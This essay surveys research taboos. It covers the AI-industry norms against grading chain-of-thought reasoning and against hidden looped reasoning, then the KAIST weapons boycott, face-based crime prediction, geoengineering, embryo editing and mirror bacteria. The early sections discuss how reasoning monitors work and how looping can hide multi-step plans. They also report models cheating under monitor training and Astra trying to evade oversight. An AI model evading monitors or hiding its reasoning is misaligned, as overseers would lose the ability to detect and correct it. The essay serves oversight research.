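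These were accidents, and the larger one at Anthropic should have been easy to catch. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of examples. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and setting up a reliable process to prevent such errors a couple of person-weeks. It admits that it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

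The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders away from the reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs, found that it had made the same mistake, and disclosed this in May 2026. OpenAI's figure of 1.5% can still mean a lot of training. Redwood Research thinks such a run might involve ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5% would be 150 billion, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's percentage refers to all of the model's RL.

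OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Redwood's reviewer, who saw a draft and got OpenAI to add missing information, mostly agreed. The reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the breach would otherwise have caused, but would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during RL. Outsiders have no obvious way to confirm that, and the earlier cases show that a company can break the rule without realizing it.

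The sanction so far has been public criticism, mixed with thanks for being open. That may be sensible, because outsiders know about these breaches from the companies' own reports, and a company that expected severe punishment would have a reason not to look for breaches. Redwood's reviewer thinks activists and company staff shouldn't focus too much on this one mistake, because other parts of training may affect the reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading does.

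### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A rule about grading the chain of thought protects very little if a model no longer needs to write one, so a related proposal is that developers should not build models that reason in hidden numerical states.

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in the largest models, before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and run again with that text as part of its input. A looped model can instead send the intermediate result back through some of its layers as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers call these numbers "neuralese" and can't yet read them reliably.

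Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 layers before the model writes anything, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. A ban on loops would therefore target the wrong property, because the danger depends on how many steps a model can take in a row without writing. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps to work out. A model with 100 layers would have to write something at least nine times on the way. If it could loop all its layers ten times, it might write nothing until the plan was finished.

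The proposal had its first public test in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that he didn't deny the use of looping. Pachocki later said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

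If so, Astra can't do ten times as much hidden reasoning as older models. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worries that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the method and taking it further. TNW reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

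The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed, asked developers only to consider whether to go ahead with an architecture like this, and to document the decision if they released the model. OpenAI could do this and still break the norm Adler had in mind. The field had apparently not agreed on what the norm was before someone was accused of breaking it.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the dispute began, asks companies to report how much computation their models can do in sequence without writing it down, and to let outsiders verify the figures. It would not forbid any design. Staff interviews and a whistleblower channel might be enough for verification, so companies wouldn't have to hand over their designs. The reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as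 the best public models of six months earlier. Each company would publish a policy on how much monitorability it would give up for better performance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI's effects, wants an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications.

Sources disagree about how much a company would lose by abstaining from looped models. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If that held for a commercial system, a company that abstained would need between two and ten times as much computing power for the same work. It would also lose some protection against competitors who train their own models on its models' visible reasoning. Astral Codex Ten expects the gains to be much smaller, because repeating a layer only reuses the knowledge already stored in it, whereas a new layer adds room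 for more. It estimates that doubling the layers by looping is worth 0.03 of a model generation, compared with about 0.25 for doubling them by adding new ones. Those figures came from asking an AI model, so they are little more than a guess.

Developers can instead use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that such a model can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this takes a "monitorability tax". Mowshowitz thinks companies should willingly accept a large tax of this kind, because customers will pay several times as much for a system they can rely on for important work.

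Research on hidden-state reasoning continues. Korbak and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025. Raschka thinks people have exaggerated the novelty of Astra's design and points to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Information, reports in *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also discussing such approaches.

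### Easier than giving up RL

A company can follow the rule against grading a model's written reasoning just by hiding that reasoning from the grader. It can still train the same model on the same tasks and sell the same product. It gives up a little performance, since OpenAI found in experiments that a small amount of training against a monitor produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than before. Further training removed that advantage, so the lasting loss is probably small compared with the loss from giving up RL that raises capabilities.

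A company that follows the rule also gets most of the benefit. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits monitoring of the reasoning with helping its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and that OpenAI promised more such monitoring when it deployed Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face, reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. A developer keeps these advantages even if every competitor breaks the rule, so it doesn't need to wait for an agreement, whereas the first company to give up RL would lose customers to its competitors.

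This also makes it difficult to tell how much the norm achieves. OpenAI might well have kept its graders from seeing the reasoning even if nobody disapproved of training on it, because OpenAI uses the reasoning. Anthropic relied on the reasoning much less in its risk reports, and Redwood Research concludes that protecting it was not among Anthropic's top priorities. Anthropic had at least two accidents before it became clear that a couple of weeks' work on protecting the reasoning might have been worth doing.

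## Two refusals by AI researchers: autonomous weapons at KAIST and predicting crime from faces

Companies that let a grader read a model's reasoning have faced little beyond public criticism. AI researchers have sometimes gone further. In 2018 a group of them threatened to boycott KAIST, a university, over autonomous weapons, and it made the promise they wanted within days. In 2020 a much larger group wrote a letter telling a publisher to reject a paper on predicting crime from faces. The publisher rejected it, though apparently before the researchers sent the letter.

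### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korean press reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott after he and his colleagues asked KAIST for assurances and received none.

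*Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) lists 57 names from 30 countries and territories, though the organisers counted 56 in their press release. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but nobody from South Korea. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. The boycott covered the whole university, so a KAIST group working on medical images would have lost collaborators too. It would last until KAIST's president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

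The signatories had little to lose from the threat, since each would lose contact with only one university. KAIST, with about 60 professors working on AI, would lose contact with some of the best-known people in the field. The timing also helped, because United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were due to resume the following week.

KAIST responded within hours, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied that it intended to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) also quotes a broader promise not to do research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

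KAIST kept the centre, and Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reports that the university would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha. The centre had four main tasks: a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, a system for training pilots, and object tracking. Walsh had been told that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and said at first that Shin's letter left some of his questions unanswered. Meanwhile, KAIST removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and began to describe Hanwha Systems as an IT firm.

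In Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), Walsh objects to letting a machine decide who lives or dies, but not to all military work by universities. He calls clearing a minefield "a perfect job for a robot". Because his objection was limited, it is hard to say what the boycott prevented. If KAIST had only ever planned the four tasks, it gave up nothing. But if the early press reports were right that it planned weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves, the boycott may have stopped them. Shin's statement is consistent with both possibilities.

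### Eight years later

OhmyNews' *전 세계 50여 명 연구자들의 카이스트 보이콧, 약속은 지켜졌나* (2026), a Korean commentary on whether KAIST kept its word, reports that nobody set up lasting monitoring of the promise. The commentary concludes that KAIST has neither kept nor broken it, because the university never defined "meaningful control". If a weapon found, identified and ranked its targets and an officer only pressed the last button, its developers could still say that a human was in control. But if the software proposed a target every ten seconds, the officer would be approving 360 an hour, and it's doubtful how much control that would be.

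KAIST's military research has grown since then. OhmyNews describes a security institute with twelve research units and two new graduate schools. Between 2019 and 2023 the government's arms procurement agency designated three specialised research centres at the university, including one on guidance for intercepting ballistic missiles and one on basic research in defence AI. In 2025 KAIST agreed with another arms maker, LIG Nex1, to set up a centre for autonomous defence systems. This may all be compatible with what Shin promised. The signatories could have asked him for a definition or a yearly list of the centre's projects before they lifted the boycott; they would have had to organise a second one to get either afterwards.

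The boycott had no visible effect on military AI as a whole. On 12 October 2026 the South Korean defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI research hubs, as The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026) reports. This hub will train robots to clear mines and dispose of bombs, which Walsh would presumably welcome. Another will work on automated target recognition for the air force, and a third will work on AI agents with support from KAIST. The armed forces are running short of conscripts and want machines to fill some of the gap.

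Hanwha Systems is developing AI-based naval combat systems and "automated engagement", according to The Korea Times' *Hanwha chair calls for stronger defense AI capabilities* (2026). Hyundai Rotem, another Korean manufacturer, agreed in October 2025 to develop drone technology with the American company Shield AI. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-based drone operation tech to be co-developed by Hyundai Rotem, Shield AI* (2025) repeats Hyundai Rotem's claim that Shield AI's software lets machines cooperate on targeting without human intervention. The finished weapons may leave more to people than the company's claim suggests. A boycott like the one against KAIST would hardly hurt arms companies, which don't depend on visits from foreign professors.

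### Criminals by photograph

In May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced a paper on software that it said could "predict if someone is a criminal, based solely on a picture of their face". The BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* reports that the university intended the software to help police prevent crime, and that the researchers claimed it was 80% accurate and had no racial bias.

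Wu and Zhang had already tested the idea in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016). They trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of them convicted criminals, and reported that all four could tell the criminals from the others.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that such results are illusions. They ask the reader to imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he has ever thought of crime, after he has decided to commit one, after he has committed it, while he is in prison, and after his release. A developer has to label each photograph criminal or non-criminal before training can begin. A developer who gives all five the same label must believe that people are born criminal and that it shows in their faces, while one who changes the label at some point must believe that the man's face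 changed with it. The law can also change while the face stays the same, as when an American state legalises marijuana.

They then explain how a program could score well anyway. In a paper by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97% accuracy, the two sets of 5,000 images differed in many ways besides the people they showed.

| | Labelled criminal | Labelled non-criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One US government database | Five other collections |
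| Subject of the photograph | Printed mugshots | Live people |
| Camera | A single model | Various |
| Original file | PNG, greyscale | JPG, colour |
| Men | 96% | 75% |

A program that labeled every man a criminal and every woman innocent would have been right about 61% of these images. One that detected traces of the camera or the file format could have come close to 100% without learning anything about faces. Hashemi and Hall admitted that such differences might have "slightly contributed"; Bowyer and colleagues think the program probably used nothing else. They trained a much simpler program on mugshots from the government database and faces from an unrelated collection, and it also told the two groups apart accurately. Wu and Zhang's study has the same weakness, because the police supplied or published the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the internet.

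The mugshots don't even show criminals. American police take one when they book a suspect, who may never be convicted.

Even if the software really were 80% accurate, it would be of little use to the police. Suppose they scanned 10,000 people, of whom 100 had committed a crime, and the software classified 80% of each group correctly. It would flag 80 guilty people and 1,980 innocent ones, so 96% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

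### The letter and the rejection

More than twenty scholars contributed to early drafts of the open letter against the Harrisburg paper, according to the Coalition for Critical Technology's *Who We Are*. They addressed it to Springer, the paper's expected publisher, and demanded that the company withdraw the paper, condemn the use of such methods and commit to publishing no similar studies.

Their moral objection was that crime data record whom the police choose to arrest and what sentences judges choose to give. Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, said in Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* that no such system could be free of racial bias, because the data are racist. This objection would still apply if the technical faults were fixed. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would send the police back to the people they already arrest most,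 and the new arrests would go into the next set of training data.

The scientific objection alone is little reason for a taboo. Reviewers can reject a paper for a bad experiment, and nobody loses much when researchers abandon a method that can't work. The letter's third demand was broader, since it would have had Springer refuse a whole category of studies in advance, presumably including better-designed ones.

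Vice reported over 1,000 signatories, the BBC 1,700 and the International Business Times later more than 2,200. The paper had been submitted to a conference whose proceedings Springer publishes. Springer said the series editor decided to reject it on 16 June and told the authors on 22 June, before the letter came out. If so, the letter could not have influenced the decision, though the uproar over the university's announcement might have. In the statement quoted by the BBC, Springer attributes the rejection to peer review and promises nothing about later papers.

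A report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) nevertheless describes outside researchers pressuring Springer to withdraw the paper, without mentioning the earlier rejection. Like other stories of past controversies, this one may deter people whether or not it is accurate.

The researchers who wrote these papers did face consequences. Harrisburg University took down its announcement at the request of the staff involved, and said that research by its staff did not necessarily reflect its views. A researcher who co-wrote the 97% paper told Bowyer and colleagues of an agreement with the journal to retract it.

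### Faces after 2020

Researchers kept making related claims. Later in 2020, *Nature Communications*, which belongs to the same publishing group as Springer, published a paper by Safra and colleagues that used machine learning to trace trustworthiness in the faces of historical paintings. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy* (2022) calls that paper a modern example of physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals character. *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* (2021) aimed to predict personality and morals from facial expressions, and presents physiognomy as an emerging field that AI has greatly boosted. Neither the Safra paper nor *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* aimed to identify criminals. Whether they broke the taboo depends on what the letter means by "similar studies", and the field has no agreed answer.

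Face analysis also continued as a business. *Facing Identity* (2024) gives the example of Faception, an Israeli company that sorts people into categories such as "terrorist" and sells mainly to homeland security and public safety agencies. In June 2020, during the protests over police killings of Black Americans, IBM stopped offering facial recognition to police and Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year. Vice asked 45 other companies whether they would stop selling facial recognition to police, and most did not answer.

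The topic now also comes up in research on general-purpose AI. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) is about how vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, encode sensitive attributes. If such a model has learned associations between faces and character, a user could draw on them even if nobody had written a paper on predicting crime from faces.

### What a conference can refuse

An open letter takes volunteers weeks of work and deals with one paper. AI conferences have tried to make ethical scrutiny routine. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The following year it introduced a checklist covering research ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. ICLR, another large conference, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

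A reviewer can use these documents to question the authors, ask for changes or recommend rejection. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found in 2020 that journal reviewers usually judged work only on its scientific merit. The institute feared that impact statements would become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It wanted stricter requirements for riskier papers and a record of papers rejected because of their risks, including the subfield and the authors' institutions. This record would show how often papers are rejected for their risks and where those papers come from. Partnership on AI recommended a separate review for risk, alongside the usual review for quality.

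Impact statements can also put honest researchers at a disadvantage. Suppose two teams submit the same method for analysing faces. One lists the ways police could abuse it, while the other says it will help people sort holiday photographs. A reviewer who relies on the statements will reject the first team's paper. Partnership on AI therefore warns against deciding that a paper is too harmful to publish solely because of the risks its authors list. Authors might also play down the importance of their work to avoid discussing its consequences.

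Conference review happens after researchers have built the system, and they can put a rejected paper online the next day. Review can stop work from starting only if researchers expect to be rejected and need the publication. Most doctoral students need to publish, but a company that makes its money from products has much less need to.

Much commercial work never comes before a conference reviewer. Faception can sell its software without publishing a paper, and OpenAI did not need a conference's permission to train Astra. Partnership on AI notes that the line between publishing AI research and releasing a product is often unclear. A company that does publish may hold back its code or data. It can say it is doing so to prevent misuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is really protecting a trade secret. Many reviewers also work in corporate AI laboratories, which may make them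 slower to condemn what their employers do.

### Whose ethics?

Critics object that this kind of review restricts inquiry. Much research that proved valuable had no obvious benefit at first, and a reviewer looking for possible harm may mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Critics also object that reviewers apply the standards of their own culture. Most AI papers are in English, some ethical concepts translate badly, and authors writing in a second language may find it hard to defend themselves.

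Partnership on AI takes both objections seriously. It thinks researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and reserve measures such as redaction for rare cases. It answers the objection about culture by arguing that peer review works even though reviewers disagree about quality, and that international human rights law provides some common ground. It also suggests giving authors other ways to discuss consequences, such as stories or parables.

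The appeal to human rights works well against software that predicts crime from faces. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that anyone charged with an offence must be presumed innocent until proved guilty, and labelling people criminals from a photograph is hard to reconcile with that. The appeal is less help to a reviewer on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general asked in 2023 for binding international rules by 2026, but by the middle of 2026, as OhmyNews complained, governments still had not agreed on any. A reviewer who rejected a Korean paper on target recognition would therefore have no such treaty to cite, only the disapproval of colleagues, few of whom have to worry about defending South Korea.

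## Research taboos in climate science and biology

The KAIST boycott lasted five days, but climate scientists discouraged research on solar geoengineering for decades without anything as formal as an open letter. That norm broke down soon after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued against it.

### Cooling the planet

The subject was solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The best-known method imitates volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, where it formed reflective particles, and the Earth's surface was on average 0.5 °C cooler the following year. Balloons or artillery could deliver sulphur to the stratosphere deliberately.

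Before 2006, few climate scientists studied solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Govindasamy Bala, an Indian climate modeller, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* that even talking about it was taboo. Ben Kravitz, who joined the field in 2007, read every paper published on the subject in a couple of days. Opponents worried that a cheap way to cool the planet would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. But the norm was unwritten and its limits were unclear. Bala and a colleague began simulating the method in 1999 and published their results, and advisers to the US president had suggested spreading reflective particles across the oceans as early as 1965. The only penalty seems to have been a loss of standing among colleagues.

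Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer, attacked the taboo in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006). Sulphur pollution near the ground contributes to more than 500,000 deaths a year, but it also cools the planet, so cleaning the air makes global warming worse. Crutzen called attempts to cut greenhouse gases "grossly unsuccessful". He estimated from the Pinatubo eruption that each million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere offsets 0.75 watts of heating per square metre. Replacing the 1.4 watts of cooling that clean air would remove would therefore take about 1.9 million tonnes. Since the particles last a year or two, maintaining that amount means adding 1 to 2 million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25–50 billion a year.

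Crutzen asked for computer models first, then small tests in the atmosphere if the models looked promising. He wrote that such research "should not be tabooed", but also that nobody should use it to justify weak climate policy. *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* (Stafford, 2006) reports that he had doubted such schemes himself until two years earlier, and that some of the early reaction to his essay was highly sceptical. The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay.

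The number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years, though from a tiny base. It is less clear how much of this growth Crutzen caused. Ina Möller, a political scientist, points out in SRM360's collection that American and British research bodies were already holding workshops in 2003 and 2004, and she thinks these may have mattered at least as much. Still, Lawrence and Crutzen's *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* dates the change to the mid-2000s, and particularly to the essay and the commentaries on it. The media scholar Declan Fahy says the essay has had a lasting influence mainly because of who wrote it.

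### A few prestigious people

The research group AI Impacts studied three valuable technologies that people had declined to pursue, or had pursued slowly: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

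Korzekwa concludes that scientific communities have unusual influence over a technology in its early stages, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the scientific view. These communities are small, and a few prestigious members can sway them. Korzekwa credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the geoengineering taboo, while the scientists who remember it tend to credit Crutzen. In either case, one well-placed person made a large difference. A taboo is therefore easy to start, since its advocates need to persuade only a few people, but it is also fragile, because any of those people can later change their mind.

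Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the three cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the research. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. Korzekwa compares an oil executive who paid for it to protect his business to a Bond villain. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they build. Korzekwa also doubts that making a topic taboo would work in AI as it did in climate science, because AI already has a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it.

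The nuclear and medical cases are not much more encouraging. The norms in those fields mostly got people to obey regulations. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training an AI model looks much like one updating a search engine. Partial success may not be enough either. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, but stopping half of AI projects would achieve much less if a single powerful system could endanger everyone.

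### From disapproval to venture capital

After 2006 the argument shifted from whether to discuss geoengineering to whether to test it outdoors. A Harvard team planned to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, but Pierrehumbert (2017), a climate physicist, called the plan "reckless" and described David Keith, one of its leaders, as Harvard's "geoengineering impresario". In 2021 the team called off a flight in Sweden that would only have tested its equipment, after the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

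Opponents of the project objected mainly to what the experiment might lead to. Korzekwa notes that this sort of opposition is circular, because people resist experiments partly for lack of evidence that the method is safe, and their resistance keeps that evidence from being gathered.

By then scientists were campaigning on both sides of the geoengineering debate. In January 2022 a group of scholars called on governments to sign a non-use agreement, under which they would refuse to fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. This would turn a weakening taboo into policy. An opponent of geoengineering writes in C2G2's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* that a ban needs institutions to implement and enforce it, so its supporters can't stay out of discussions about governance. In 2023 more than 60 scientists, including Keith and the retired NASA scientist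 James Hansen, published a letter asking for more research, including both simulations and field experiments (This Is Not Cool, 2023).

The money has since gone to the second group. Governments had spent little for many years, and the German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* (2018) traces most early funding to a few private donors, mainly American. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) counts less than $6 million of known funding in 2020 and more than $60 million in 2025, and thinks the real sums are at least three to four times higher. ARIA, a British research agency, was the largest public funder in 2025. It provided over $55 million, some of it for five projects that plan outdoor tests.

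Stardust, an Israeli-American company that wants to sell solar geoengineering technology, has raised $75 million, which SRM360 says is more than any single donor or government has provided. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement puts known funding for 2025 at $120 million, half of it from Stardust's latest round. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* lists sources totalling about €127 million for that year, about 60% of it public money. According to SRM360 (2026), philanthropists had provided $102 million in all by the end of 2025, governments $87.5 million and commercial investors $77.5 million, so nearly all of the commercial money went to Stardust.

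*Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter, reported that Stardust was planning controlled tests in the air for April 2026. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reported that the company revealed in May what its particles are made of, and that there were calls for oversight in the US Congress. Korzekwa's 2023 claim that climate scientists and activists had effectively prevented research on solar geoengineering now looks out of date, at least for indoor work, although no government has deployed the technology.

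Geoengineering compares poorly with AI for the years when the taboo held, because only a few groups had the skills, there were no customers, and a balloon experiment needed a launch site and a permit, which opponents could try to block. The comparison has improved as private money has entered the field. Investors who give a start-up $75 million presumably expect governments to pay for its product one day, and a company with its own money can ignore the disapproval that kept professors away. Simulations were always hard to police because anyone with a climate model and a computer could run one, and small AI experiments are hard to police for the same reason.

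### Edited children

Geneticists could draw a clearer line. Editing the DNA of an early human embryo can change nearly every cell of the future child, who can pass the change on. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that research on embryos in a dish could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it should happen.

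Scientists had a clear taboo against starting pregnancies with edited human embryos, but they had not settled whether it should be permanent. In 2017 the US National Academies said that trials might be acceptable one day, for serious diseases and under strict oversight. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took this as encouragement. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child with edited genes was born later. Doctors could already stop a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation, so the editing exposed the children to risk for little medical benefit.

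Several foreign scientists had known what He Jiankui was planning. Some privately advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm in time. Once he went public, the organisers of a second summit, where he presented the work, condemned it, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

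No other team is known to have produced an edited child since. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and no birth followed. The lack of further births is better evidence of restraint than the early years of geoengineering, because He Jiankui had shown that embryo editing could produce a child and many fertility clinics could probably learn to do it. But the taboo is probably not the only reason. About 75 countries forbid the practice, and since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications. Scientists who hold back may fear prison, where He Jiankui was sent, rather than their colleagues' disapproval.

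Most families also lose little by forgoing embryo editing. A couple who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have a clinic test several embryos and implant one without it. Editing has an advantage over testing only when every embryo would be affected, for example when both parents have the same recessive disease, and such couples are rare. Families would lose much more if editing could safely lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, or give children traits their parents wanted.

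Some investors seem to expect a larger market. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, started with a similar aim. Preventive said it would establish whether editing was safe before anyone used it. Neither company had announced a birth, so neither had crossed the line drawn in 2015, but openly raising money for such work would have been hard to imagine in the months after He's announcement. In May 2025 three international bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos for pregnancies.

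Embryo editing resembles AI in that many groups could do it with fairly ordinary equipment and outsiders may learn of it too late. But few parents need an edited embryo, while many companies want more capable AI. Breaking the taboo on embryo editing also produces a child whose DNA can confirm or refute the scientist's claims, whereas someone who trained a forbidden kind of AI agent could keep it on a private server and describe it as something else.

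### Bacteria in the mirror

He broke an existing norm, whereas biologists who worry about mirror bacteria are trying to establish one before anyone can make such bacteria.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It couldn't evolve from ordinary life, since evolution would have to reverse all those molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) estimates that this is at least a decade away.

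They fear that nothing would stop such an organism from spreading. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape. The body constantly clears ordinary bacteria that leak through the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Many common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions could too. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain and that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first.

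The warning had 38 authors, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of the 38, which makes the warning unusually credible because they were arguing against their own project. If Korzekwa is right about prestige, the group's standing may also have persuaded many people before anyone read the technical report. Crutzen had used his standing for the opposite purpose, to open a subject to research.

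They recommended that nobody be permitted to do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say plainly they won't support it. A rule about goals is easy to evade, as with a ban on research "explicitly aimed" at conscious AI, so they also recommended that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They suggested considering monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They did not rely on safeguards such as engineering the bacteria to need a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, because removing such a safeguard would be easy compared with building the first cell.

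The norm against building mirror bacteria still allows chemists to make individual mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, which resist breakdown in the body and could become long-lasting drugs. Scientists may also keep working on building ordinary cells from scratch, and may study how to detect mirror bacteria or defend against them, provided nobody builds one. According to Adamala and colleagues, other methods can supply nearly everything useful that mirror bacteria might produce. If so, scientists give up very little by following the norm.

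But the permitted work makes the forbidden work easier. Once biologists can assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, and chemists can make mirror versions of those parts, somebody could combine the two methods to build a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues know this and want the limits reviewed as the science advances. The norm would therefore have to tighten over time, and each change would restrict people whose work had previously been allowed.

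The response so far has been mostly agreement. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The norm is closer to a moratorium than to a permanent taboo because it has a condition for ending, but the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. The signatories who wrote for Think Global Health want lasting policy as well as self-restraint, because they find it hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person from using the technology once it exists.

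Nobody can yet say whether the norm against building mirror bacteria works, because no laboratory could have built one by now anyway. But scientists who might have spent the next decade trying have publicly given up the project, and a young researcher would have trouble finding a grant or a supervisor for it.

For AI, this case mainly shows the conditions that advocates of a taboo would have needed: a few specialised groups, little money at stake, unusual ingredients that suppliers could track, and ten years' warning. Most of these might still hold for a kind of AI system that nobody has built and no customer is asking for. Almost none hold for reinforcement learning on language models, although the largest training runs do need many specialised chips, which could be tracked.

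### What a funding limit cost

The cost of a restriction is usually a guess. For American research on embryonic stem cells, economists have measured part of it.

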